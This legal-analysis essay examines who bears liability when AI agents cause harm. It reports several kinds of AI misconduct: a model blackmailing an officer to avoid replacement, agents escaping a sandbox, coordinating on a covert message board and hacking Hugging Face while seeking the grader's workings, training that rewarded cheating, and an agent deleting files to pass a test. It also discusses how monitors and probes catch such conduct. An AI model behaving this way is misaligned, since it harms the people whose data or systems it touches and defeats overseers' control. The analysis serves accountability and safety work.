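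The transcripts suggest that control varies with the emotion. Under added desperation, the model went through its options frantically but still planned, settling on a threat because it seemed the only way to survive. Under strong anger, it gave up its leverage. The model would therefore have a better claim to have lost control when angry than when desperate. In either case, a researcher induced the emotion, which is closer to drugging somebody than to provoking them. Most of the blame would therefore move to the researcher.

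The evaluative conception requires a judgement that other people are willing to defend. Alex's desperation would have to reflect the judgement that being replaced would be terrible for it. Companies routinely replace software without wronging it, so most jurors would reject that judgement unless they believed that Alex had something to lose. The steering results can't establish that it did. They don't even show that the judgement was Alex's own, because the same vectors track other characters' emotions and the researchers found none specific to the assistant.

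With the "nervous" vector reduced, the model calmly reasoned that blackmail was ethically justified because it would prevent pointless destruction and preserve marriages. It would have no excuse on the mechanistic conception, since no surge of feeling had overwhelmed it. On the evaluative conception, it would look worse than the desperate Alex because it reached a bad judgement calmly.

Even if one of these pleas succeeded, it would reduce only Alex's blame. The company that gave Alex access to the emails would still bear whatever blame it had before.

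### Proposals to punish AI itself

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks criminal law could apply to AI directly. His argument starts from corporations, which courts convict even though corporations have no bodies to imprison. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports that he suggests adapting human punishments, with deletion replacing the death penalty and work for the public good replacing community service. Hallevy has also suggested that an AI might be able to use human defences, with a malfunction treated something like insanity and a computer virus something like intoxication. If courts accepted this, an agent's internal state might reduce its own punishment, and an agent that somebody had secretly steered would have a strong case.

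Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing an AI could express condemnation and discourage other developers from making similar products. They still reject the idea because they think its drawbacks are too great, and would instead have the law designate a responsible person to answer for an AI's crimes. Gervais and Nay object that a system that can't be deterred or shamed is a poor target for punishment, and that any financial penalty would fall on its developer or deployer anyway.

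The comparison with corporations also has a weakness. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. These people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and declaring it a legal person would not create one. Abbott and Sarch's responsible person would serve that role, but accountability would then rest mostly on a human in practice.

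### The comparison with psychopaths

A more philosophical objection to punishing AI is that it lacks moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines this objection by comparing AI agents to psychopaths, meaning capable, strategic people who pursue their own goals without empathy or remorse, rather than impulsive criminals. AI agents are also good at finding means to an end and, on Nerantzi's account, feel nothing about the people they harm. The causes differ, because a psychopath is a conscious person with an emotional deficit, while there is no good evidence that an AI is conscious.

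Philosophers have long disagreed about whether psychopaths are fully responsible, which makes them a useful comparison for AI. Some studies suggest that psychopaths don't properly distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting somebody, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. If people need moral emotions to understand why harming others is wrong, perhaps neither a psychopath nor an AI deserves blame. Yet criminal courts regularly convict psychopaths who know what they are doing. Anyone who approves of those convictions needs some other reason for exempting AI from blame.

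The comparison with psychopaths is complicated by evidence that the model represents moral emotions too, since the emotion words that Sofroniew and colleagues used include "guilty", "remorseful" and "compassionate". Some representations also seem to restrain the model, because it justified itself coolly without "nervous". But Nerantzi's argument is about emotions that somebody feels, and a representation of guilt might only be like the knowledge of guilt that a psychopath gets from books.

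An emotion-like internal state does not by itself reduce an AI agent's blame, whether or not criminal responsibility requires felt moral emotions. If it does, an agent that feels nothing is not responsible, so there is no blame to reduce. Otherwise, the agent might be responsible, but courts would still need a reason to give it leniency designed for people who feel rage or terror.

### What the public wants

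People may want to punish AI whatever philosophers conclude. Ungless and colleagues review studies in which participants blamed AI systems for harm, though usually less than they blamed humans who did the same thing. In work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants held AI moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish it. Yet they were mostly unwilling to let it own assets or have the independence that would make punishment possible. They also doubted that punishment would deter AI or give it what it deserved, and thought punishment might at best reform it.

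People can behave with less restraint than their survey answers suggest. In an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, participants who found that a computer had given them an unfair share of some money gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel that the courts have punished the wrong party or nobody. This matters because victims can't just decide to be satisfied by a penalty on the developer. But it only weakly supports punishing AI, since the participants themselves expected little from such punishment, and the client in the running case needs the $100,000 more than the agent's deletion. Public anger at the machine could even help the companies. Ungless and colleagues cite the idea of "agency laundering", in which a company uses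 an algorithm to distance itself from results it is responsible for.

### Provoked dogs

The best legal example in the firm's favour is the law on injuries by dogs, where a dog's agitation can affect who bears the loss even though the dog can't be a defendant. Under the Illinois Animal Control Act, the owner of a dog that injures somebody without provocation must pay for the whole injury. In *Nelson v. Lewis* (1976), a girl aged two and a half stepped on a Dalmatian's tail while it was chewing a bone, and it scratched her eye. An Illinois appeal court held that even an accidental act could be provocation, and the owner did not have to pay. In *Kirkham v. Will* (2000), another Illinois appeal court approved a test based on how a normal dog would react in similar circumstances, which closely resembles the reasonable person test in the law of manslaughter.

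The software firm could argue that the technician provoked its agent much as the girl provoked the Dalmatian. This supports the view that a court can consider what upset a non-person without deciding whether that non-person has a mind or deserves blame, but the analogy is otherwise weak.

The girl was both the provoker and the victim. The client who owned the lost archive never dealt with the agent, so the firm can't claim that the client provoked it. The firm could raise the technician's behaviour only when arguing with the studio about their shares of the blame. Even that argument is weakened because the firm also provoked the agent, just as a dog owner who had been threatening the dog all morning would get little sympathy for complaining that a visitor then shouted at it.

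Nobody knows what a normal model is. Most people have some idea of what a dog will put up with, but models vary widely. The rejections that raised Gemma's frustration scores, for example, barely affected most other models. If courts compared each model only with itself, a developer would benefit from having trained an unusually excitable one. A dog also usually growls before it bites, whereas an agent's state may leave no trace in its messages, so a technician can't be expected to notice it.

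Gervais and Nay identify the most important difference, which is that people choose an AI system's objectives and architecture, whereas nobody designs a dog. A dog's nature can reasonably be enough to explain why it bites when somebody steps on its tail. But when an agent deletes files because somebody berated it, a court can also ask why its makers built it to react like that.

### Does emotional language protect companies?

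"The agent panicked and deleted the archive" makes the agent sound like the culprit and leaves out the firm, the technician and the developer. Critics of emotional language worry that companies will benefit from such sentences even where the law doesn't accept them as a defence, because they influence journalists, customers and perhaps jurors. Gervais and Nay describe a similar danger in the opposite approach. If lawyers treat an AI's behaviour as having no legal significance, each company can blame the system's autonomy and avoid responsibility.

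Sofroniew and colleagues accept that describing AI in human terms can lead to misplaced trust and excessive attachment. But they argue that refusing to do so also has drawbacks, because emotional words can refer to measurable patterns and help researchers predict what a model will do. Their results partly support this. Somebody who knew only what "desperate" and "calm" mean in people could have guessed the direction of the results for both blackmail and the impossible coding tasks. Across seven of these coding tasks, moving from strong steering against "desperate" to strong steering toward it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

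Other predictions would have failed. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both made blackmail less common, so knowing whether an emotion is pleasant isn't enough to predict its effect. Few people would have guessed that steering toward "peaceful" would make Mythos Preview more destructive. Emotional words are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but someone has to test each one on the model in question.

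Where the predictions hold, a firm that has read that threats and impossible tasks may raise a desperation-like state, and that such a state can promote cheating, will struggle to say later that the cheating was unforeseeable. Anthropic has an interest in how people describe its models' failures, but it published these findings, and future plaintiffs can quote them.

Peiris's alternative description, of a situation with few options left, would often be more useful to a court. It predicts much of the same behaviour, and it draws attention to the deadline and the lack of a way to stop, both of which particular people chose. An expert can still report a "desperate" reading, provided they say in the same sentence who put the agent in that position.

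## When is the developer to blame?

A developer is to blame for an agent's damage if the developer should have expected its model to do that kind of damage under ordinary pressure and skipped a reasonable step that would have prevented it. Emotion vectors can help prove this, but training records, test results and ignored warnings will usually be stronger evidence. In the European Union, new product-liability rules remove the need to prove carelessness, but they cover only some kinds of loss.

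### The Hugging Face intrusion

The fullest public record of what a developer can get wrong comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI filled all three roles, so nobody else's instructions need to be considered when assigning blame.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised from folder names in a shared store of software packages.

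Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the code that proved a successful break-in, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. On either account, many of the agents were trying to pass a test they could not pass honestly, much like the agent in the running case.

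Warning signs had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and attacked the software store to try to reach the internet. By 26 May other agents had reached it, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The store crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

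The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI now accepts that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

Both analyses of the agents' behaviour relied on text. OpenAI reviewed written reasoning, actions and final outputs. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Neither analysis includes emotion-probe readings, so we don't know whether anything like desperation rose as the agents failed. The agents often wrote excitedly when they found the board, but their words are weak evidence of their internal states. If OpenAI still has the weights, it could recompute the activations from the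 transcripts and check them for signs of desperation.

### The attorneys general

In their letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They asked the company to stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely. They also said it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

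California opened its own investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The states were still gathering evidence at that point.

Consumer-protection law fits this incident poorly because it mostly concerns what a company tells or sells to the public. The agents' victim was another company, and OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. If Hugging Face wanted compensation, negligence would be a more natural claim.

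### What the client must prove in the United States

In a negligence claim, the client in the running case would have to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for deciding this. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

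Suppose customers use a developer's model for a million file jobs a year, and in one job out of every 100,000 the agent destroys data worth $20,000. That makes ten losses a year, totaling $200,000. Extra testing that cost $50,000 and prevented half of them would save $100,000, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic, but it explains why a developer with many customers may have to take precautions that would be unreasonable for a small firm.

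The client could also argue that the model was a defective product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. A product can also be defective because it lacked reasonable instructions or warnings. Although lawyers call this strict liability, both tests depend on what the maker could have foreseen, so they are close to negligence in practice. Claimants have an easier task in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

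American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. The Restatement defines a product as a tangible good, or something else that companies distribute and people use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the chatbot's output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the judge's early ruling does not bind other courts.

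On that reasoning, the client's claim looks fairly strong, because the agent deleted files rather than expressing a harmful idea. But many states limit tort claims for purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The developer would also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the Restatement, the supplier of a sound component is not liable just because someone else used it to build a dangerous product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in that work and so helped to cause the defect. The client therefore needs to find something wrong with the model itself.

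### Training that rewards cheating

A model might delete the files because training left it prone to desperation or taught it that cheating is rewarded. The second explanation is easier to prove, since the developer has records of what it rewarded.

In one example from OpenAI's investigation, an agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up that let it reach the original, which it copied into its answer. The automated grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that, over the training runs behind the incident, agents increasingly cheated and probed systems they weren't supposed to touch.

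A developer that accidentally rewards the wrong behavior is not necessarily negligent. OpenAI says that infrastructure faults and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that a model can solve every task as intended. But it also says it has studied this problem for about a decade, so it had good reason to check how its highest-scoring agents were succeeding. Its later review of millions of runs shows that such a check was possible, although the reviewers had newer techniques and knew what to look for. In the running case, the client should ask the developer whether its training ever rewarded an agent for passing a test by deleting or altering what the test measured.

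The argument about desperation would rely on comparisons with other models. Post-training reduced expressed distress in two of Gemma's rivals, so a calmer-sounding model was clearly possible. Soligo and colleagues also trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of better and worse replies, which cut the share of highly frustrated replies in their tests from 35% to 0.3% without making the model less capable. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model sound calmer, but the researchers did not test whether the calmer Gemma would destroy fewer files.

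### Is a calmer model a safer design?

An alternative design does not help a claimant if it would prevent the injury but create other dangers at least as great. This seriously weakens the argument that the developer should have trained its model to be calm, because steering Mythos Preview toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more destructive.

Suppose 1% of file jobs are impossible, and the existing model destroys data in 10% of those and in 0.1% of ordinary jobs. Suppose also that training the model to be calm halves the rate for impossible jobs but doubles it for ordinary ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 jobs.

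| | Existing model | Calmer model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 1,000 impossible jobs | 100 | 50 |
| Losses in 99,000 ordinary jobs | 99 | 198 |
| Total | 199 | 248 |

On these invented figures, the calmer model would probably have saved the client's archive but would have destroyed more data overall. So the client's expert would have to test the proposed alternative on ordinary jobs as well as on jobs like the studio's.

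Training might also hide the state without removing it. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained not to express emotions could learn to conceal them. Sonnet 4.5 cheated while sounding calm, which suggests that penalising distressed language might only remove a sign that would have alerted the technician. To show that training had worked, the developer would need to check that both the internal readings and the harmful behaviour had fallen.

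A better alternative is to train the model to stop, leave the files alone and report that it can't finish. This training would address the deletion whatever the "desperate" vector represents. OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more honest about their failures and less likely to exploit graders.

The instructions and software around a model can also greatly change how it behaves. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it normally gives customers. The model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its level under the lighter instructions used for research. A developer could supply similar protections by default. But if the software firm then removed them, the firm would be mainly at fault.

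### Releasing a model without testing it under pressure

For most purposes, a defendant only has to be able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, it is enough that the developer in the running case could have foreseen that an agent unable to finish a job might do something destructive to appear successful, even if it did not foresee the agent's desperation.

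Developers already had plenty of reason to expect that. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

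The research on emotion vectors helps developers identify which conditions to test, mainly repeated failure and impossible tasks. A developer that now tests its model only on solvable tasks with patient users leaves out the conditions most likely to cause trouble. But another developer can't tell from a result on Sonnet 4.5 how its own model will behave, so the research is better evidence that the developer should have tested these conditions than that it knew what would happen.

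The test can be simple. The developer could give the model copies of files to move, set a deadline it can't meet, let it delete things, and count how often it destroys an original. In the invented replays of the running case, the agent deleted the uncopied files 60% of the time. If the developer had run similar jobs five times, the chance of seeing no deletion would have been 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The client could fairly say that even a brief test would have revealed the problem.

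Rare failures are much harder to find. If a model completes 300 such jobs without a deletion, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a deletion. A developer that tested sensibly, found nothing, and watched for problems after release would therefore have a good defense to a negligence claim over a very rare deletion.

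### Failing to monitor

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor their models, but in different ways. Anthropic's methods include running emotion probes during training. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 covers the model's apparent emotions under model welfare and covers monitoring for misconduct separately. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that fewer than 0.01% of outputs involved attempts to get round safeguards or network restrictions or, in a few cases, to use services illegitimately.

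OpenAI's plan relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or destructive behaviour. The company is extending this to training, tests and its own use of coding agents, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event and have them pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

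If an agent cheats while its text sounds calm, an emotion probe might catch the cheating when a text monitor misses it. The probe also takes little compute. In a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, reading one emotion at one layer takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while producing the token takes roughly 100 billion.

False alarms are the larger problem. Suppose one job in 10,000 ends in destruction, and a probe raises an alarm in 80% of those jobs and 2% of the others. In a million jobs, it would catch 80 of the 100 destructive ones but raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 250 would be genuine. Mythos Preview had a high reading in one harmless case, where it apologized honestly after 847 failed attempts.

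Whether monitoring for desperation is a reasonable safer design therefore depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. Ending 20,000 harmless jobs would be very disruptive, but asking a human to confirm the next deletion would cause little disruption. The developer could reply that the agent should ask before deleting any file that has no copy, whatever the probe shows. That rule is simpler and would have saved the archive, so the client would do better to propose it than a probe.

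The developer might also argue that its competitors don't use emotion probes on customers' jobs. Industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply them. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes a similar complaint about AI laboratories. He says he doesn't know why they don't analyse their agents' logs, which "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". His company was the victim, but his criticism is hard to dismiss because OpenAI's own staff had seen some of the warning signs.

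If the software firm downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, the developer would have no activations or text to monitor. The developer would also be less able to intervene if it hosted the model but had promised its customers not to inspect their data. These limits make testing and warnings more important.

### Failing to warn the deployer

The client never dealt with the developer, so a useful warning would have gone to the software firm. It would have said that the model may cheat or destroy data when it can't finish a job, and that every agent needs a way to stop and should not be able to delete the only copy of anything. A warning that "this model may exhibit desperation" would not have told the firm what to change.

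The client would also have to show that the right warning would have saved the archive. In the invented replays, removing the threat of replacement prevented only a few of the deletions, while adding a way to stop prevented most of them. A warning to provide a way to stop would therefore probably have saved the archive if the firm had followed it, but a warning about threats probably would not have. Some states help claimants by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning.

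Publishing a research paper is a poor substitute for warning customers. A small software firm may never read a study of a model's activations, but it has to read the developer's instructions to build its agent. The developer could respond that a company selling file-moving agents already knew that deletion permissions were dangerous. That is a good answer if the developer only failed to mention the general risk of data loss, but not if the developer had test results showing that repeated failure made its model much more likely to delete files.

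A warning also does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. If a modest change to training would stop most of these deletions, the developer should normally make that change as well as warn of the risk.

### What changes under the EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. It will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products, but an older model could come under the new rules if an update changed it substantially.

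Each member state must write the rules into national law by that date and, with limited exceptions, can't make them stricter or weaker. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and its developer as a manufacturer. In America, whether software is a product remains an open question. In the running case, the software firm is the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. The client could claim against both. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If the firm had built its agent on such a model, the firm, not the model's creator, would be liable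 for defects in the model.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used, even in part, for professional purposes. The client can therefore claim for a private archive, but not for one they also used for work, and the studio could not claim for its own business files. If the client could have restored the archive from a backup for free, there would normally be no loss to compensate.

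Purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves under the new rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses. If an agent under pressure sent a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer would need to rely on another law.

### Proving a defect in the EU

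A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and it is foreseeable that a technician will set an unrealistic deadline and lose patience. The Directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer remains liable for harm when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore couldn't avoid liability by warning that its model may become desperate. But releasing a calmer model later would not by itself show that the earlier one was defective.

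The client would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the client has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. That can include new documents compiled from evidence the developer already has. A client might argue that this covers activations recomputed from stored text. The developer would object that recomputing them means running an experiment, and the Directive doesn't clearly settle which of them is right.

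A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes the files it was supposed to move looks similar, but the developer would blame the firm's agent rather than its own model.

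A further presumption covers technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, the client only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The introductory text gives the example of a causal link that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The client would then not have to prove that desperation caused the deletion. The defendants may rebut any of these presumptions, so they would be the main users of replays and probes.

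### The developer's defences in the EU

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the research. New findings count for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to update it is a form of control. For a model that customers use over the internet, that could last until the developer retires it. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest, and may keep existing national rules that exclude it.

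In the running case, the defect is that the model destroys files when it can't finish a job. Anyone could discover this by giving it an impossible job, without knowing anything about its activations. The client therefore has a convincing reply if the developer argues that nobody could have known about desperation vectors when it released the model.

The developer's best defence is the one for component makers, who are not liable if they prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The software firm's threat, the deletion permissions it granted and its failure to provide a way to stop were all part of the agent's design. If the same model safely reports failure in another company's agent that allows it to, the developer would have a strong case that the firm made the agent dangerous. The defence should fail if the model deletes files even in well-designed agents.

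## When does blame fall on the deployer or the user?

The deployer is often the easiest party to blame, because it decides how much pressure the agent works under and how much damage the agent can do. A user is to blame mainly for making demands that a careful person would know were risky, or for deliberately pushing an agent into doing something forbidden. Shouting at an agent usually isn't enough to put the user at fault. A user's conduct will rarely excuse the deployer and developer unless the user provoked the agent on purpose and the companies had taken reasonable precautions.

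### Pressure and permissions

In the running case, the software firm threatened to replace the agent, let it delete files and gave it no way to stop and ask for help. The threat is the weakest of these grounds for a claim, although it sounds the worst. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether threats make agents behave worse. Keeping the threat could still be careless, because deleting a sentence from the instructions takes so little effort that even a small risk would justify it. But the client must also show that the threat caused the loss, and in the invented replays, removing it prevented only a few of the deletions.

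The technician set the impossible deadline, but the firm's software accepted it. If the old drive held two terabytes and the files copied at 100 megabytes a second, a complete transfer would take about five and a half hours. The software could have calculated this before the job started and refused a one-hour limit. A deployer that sets the impossible target itself, such as by promising every customer a migration within an hour, has even less excuse.

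Endless retries are just as easy to prevent. In the experiment on Qwen, the reading for a task going badly rose until about the tenth failure, so a limit of three attempts would have avoided much of the rise in that model. But the agent must be able to report failure, or the limit gives it a reason to cheat on the third attempt.

The client's best point is that the agent had no way to stop, because adding one prevented most of the deletions in the replays. But an agent may not always use a stop option. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access. The agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to hand over to their owners. They readily asked people for detailed instructions, though, so they would probably have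 used a stop option some of the time. A careful firm would also use ordinary software to end the job after several failures, without waiting for the agent to ask.

Wide permissions make any failure worse. Shapira and colleagues tested an agent that was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. The software firm could have let its agent only mark files for deletion, and used an ordinary program to delete each file after comparing it with its copy. That would have saved the archive whether the agent was desperate, mistaken or pursuing the wrong goal. The law firm Mallesons similarly argues that the danger of data theft comes from combining sensitive data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

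A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also steer it, perhaps adding a little desperation in the hope of making the agent more persistent. The experiments on blackmail and cheating should make any firm wary of this, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest that adding calm isn't reliably safe either. A firm should therefore test a steered model before giving it access to customers' files. The developer could fairly object that the firm had changed the product. Under the EU's new directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer, and steering that made a model more dangerous would probably count as a substantial modification.

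### Was the software firm negligent?

The client had no contract with the firm. But a firm that moves a photo studio's files knows that many of them matter to the studio's clients, so it should expect those clients to suffer if the files disappear.

Suppose the firm runs 20,000 migrations a year, of which 20 are impossible. At the rates in the replays, the agent would destroy files in 12 of those 20 jobs if it had no way to stop, and in two or three if it had one. If the average loss is $10,000 per job, a way to stop would prevent about $96,000 of losses a year. It would take a few days of programming, plus staff time to answer the agent's questions. A firm that left it out would be negligent by Hand's formula, even if its staff knew nothing about emotion vectors.

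The firm might reply that it trusted the developer, which had sold the model as suitable for unattended work. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about the model's hidden tendencies, but a poor one to a complaint about deletion permissions, because letting any worker or program destroy the only copy of a file is risky. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. By that standard, the software firm may deserve a share, because its choices clearly contributed.

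A deployer can also be careless in choosing a model. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in which renters alleged that an automated screening score disproportionately kept out Black and Hispanic applicants, particularly those with housing vouchers. The court let the Fair Housing Act claim proceed against both the landlord and the company that made the score. Mukherjee and Chang regard choosing and using a flawed tool as the landlord's own negligent act. The software firm would be in a similar position if it had picked a model known to become distressed after repeated rejection and used it for work that often fails. But the client would still have to show that another model would have kept the files.

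### Could the firm be liable as the agent's employer?

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this rule applied to AI agents, the client could recover damages from the firm without showing that the firm's instructions or permissions were at fault.

An act done in anger can still fall within an employee's job. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), a petrol-station attendant refused a customer's request to print some documents, abused him, followed him to his car and beat him. The UK Supreme Court held the supermarket liable, because the attendant's job was to deal with customers and the attack followed directly from that. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a building worker threw a hammer at another company's employee during an argument about the work. The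 California Supreme Court held his employer liable.

An employer may not be liable when an employee acts on a personal grudge. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court considered another claim against Morrisons, after an internal auditor published the payroll data of thousands of colleagues. He had received the data for his work, but he leaked it to harm the company, which had disciplined him. The court held that Morrisons was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* similarly excludes from the scope of employment an employee's independent course of conduct that is not intended to serve any purpose of the employer.

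Under these rules, deleting the archive falls within the agent's work, because the agent was moving files it had been told to move and deleted some to pass the firm's own test. Its desperation matters no more than the attendant's rage did. The blackmail test is harder, because Alex, the email assistant, threatened a company officer to avoid being replaced, which served no company purpose. A company in that position could compare Alex to the vengeful auditor.

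Courts should be slow to accept that comparison. A victim can still sue an employee who acts out of spite, but nobody can sue Alex. Treating self-preservation as a private motive would leave the victim with less protection because the wrongdoer was a machine. It would also resemble the autonomy defence that California has banned.

Employer-style liability is also hard to apply to agents because an employer usually answers for an employee's wrong, and an agent has no legal duties to breach. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same act would have been wrongful if a person had done it. A person who deleted somebody's only copy of an archive to pass a test would be liable. The court would also have to decide who the employer was. The studio chose the files and the deadline, but the software firm controlled the instructions, tools and permissions, so the firm looks more like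 an employer and the studio more like a customer.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers both the comparison and proposals to make AI agents legal persons misplaced. But the comparison has an old precedent. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Roman masters were answerable for the business dealings of slaves, who were not legal persons. A master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but if the slave was managing a fund the master had provided, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. A modern equivalent would make the firm's liability depend on what it had authorised, but a cap would be unfair to the client, who never agreed to the agent's involvement.

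Under ordinary vicarious liability, the studio is already liable if its technician was careless in setting the deadline for its job. His bad temper doesn't change this.

### Four kinds of user

Product makers must plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeals court held a tyre maker liable for a high-speed crash. Its tyres were rated for 85 miles an hour, but the company could have foreseen that somebody would fit them to a sports car and drive faster. Companies that sell agents should likewise expect customers to rush the agents, insult them and ask them to do impossible things.

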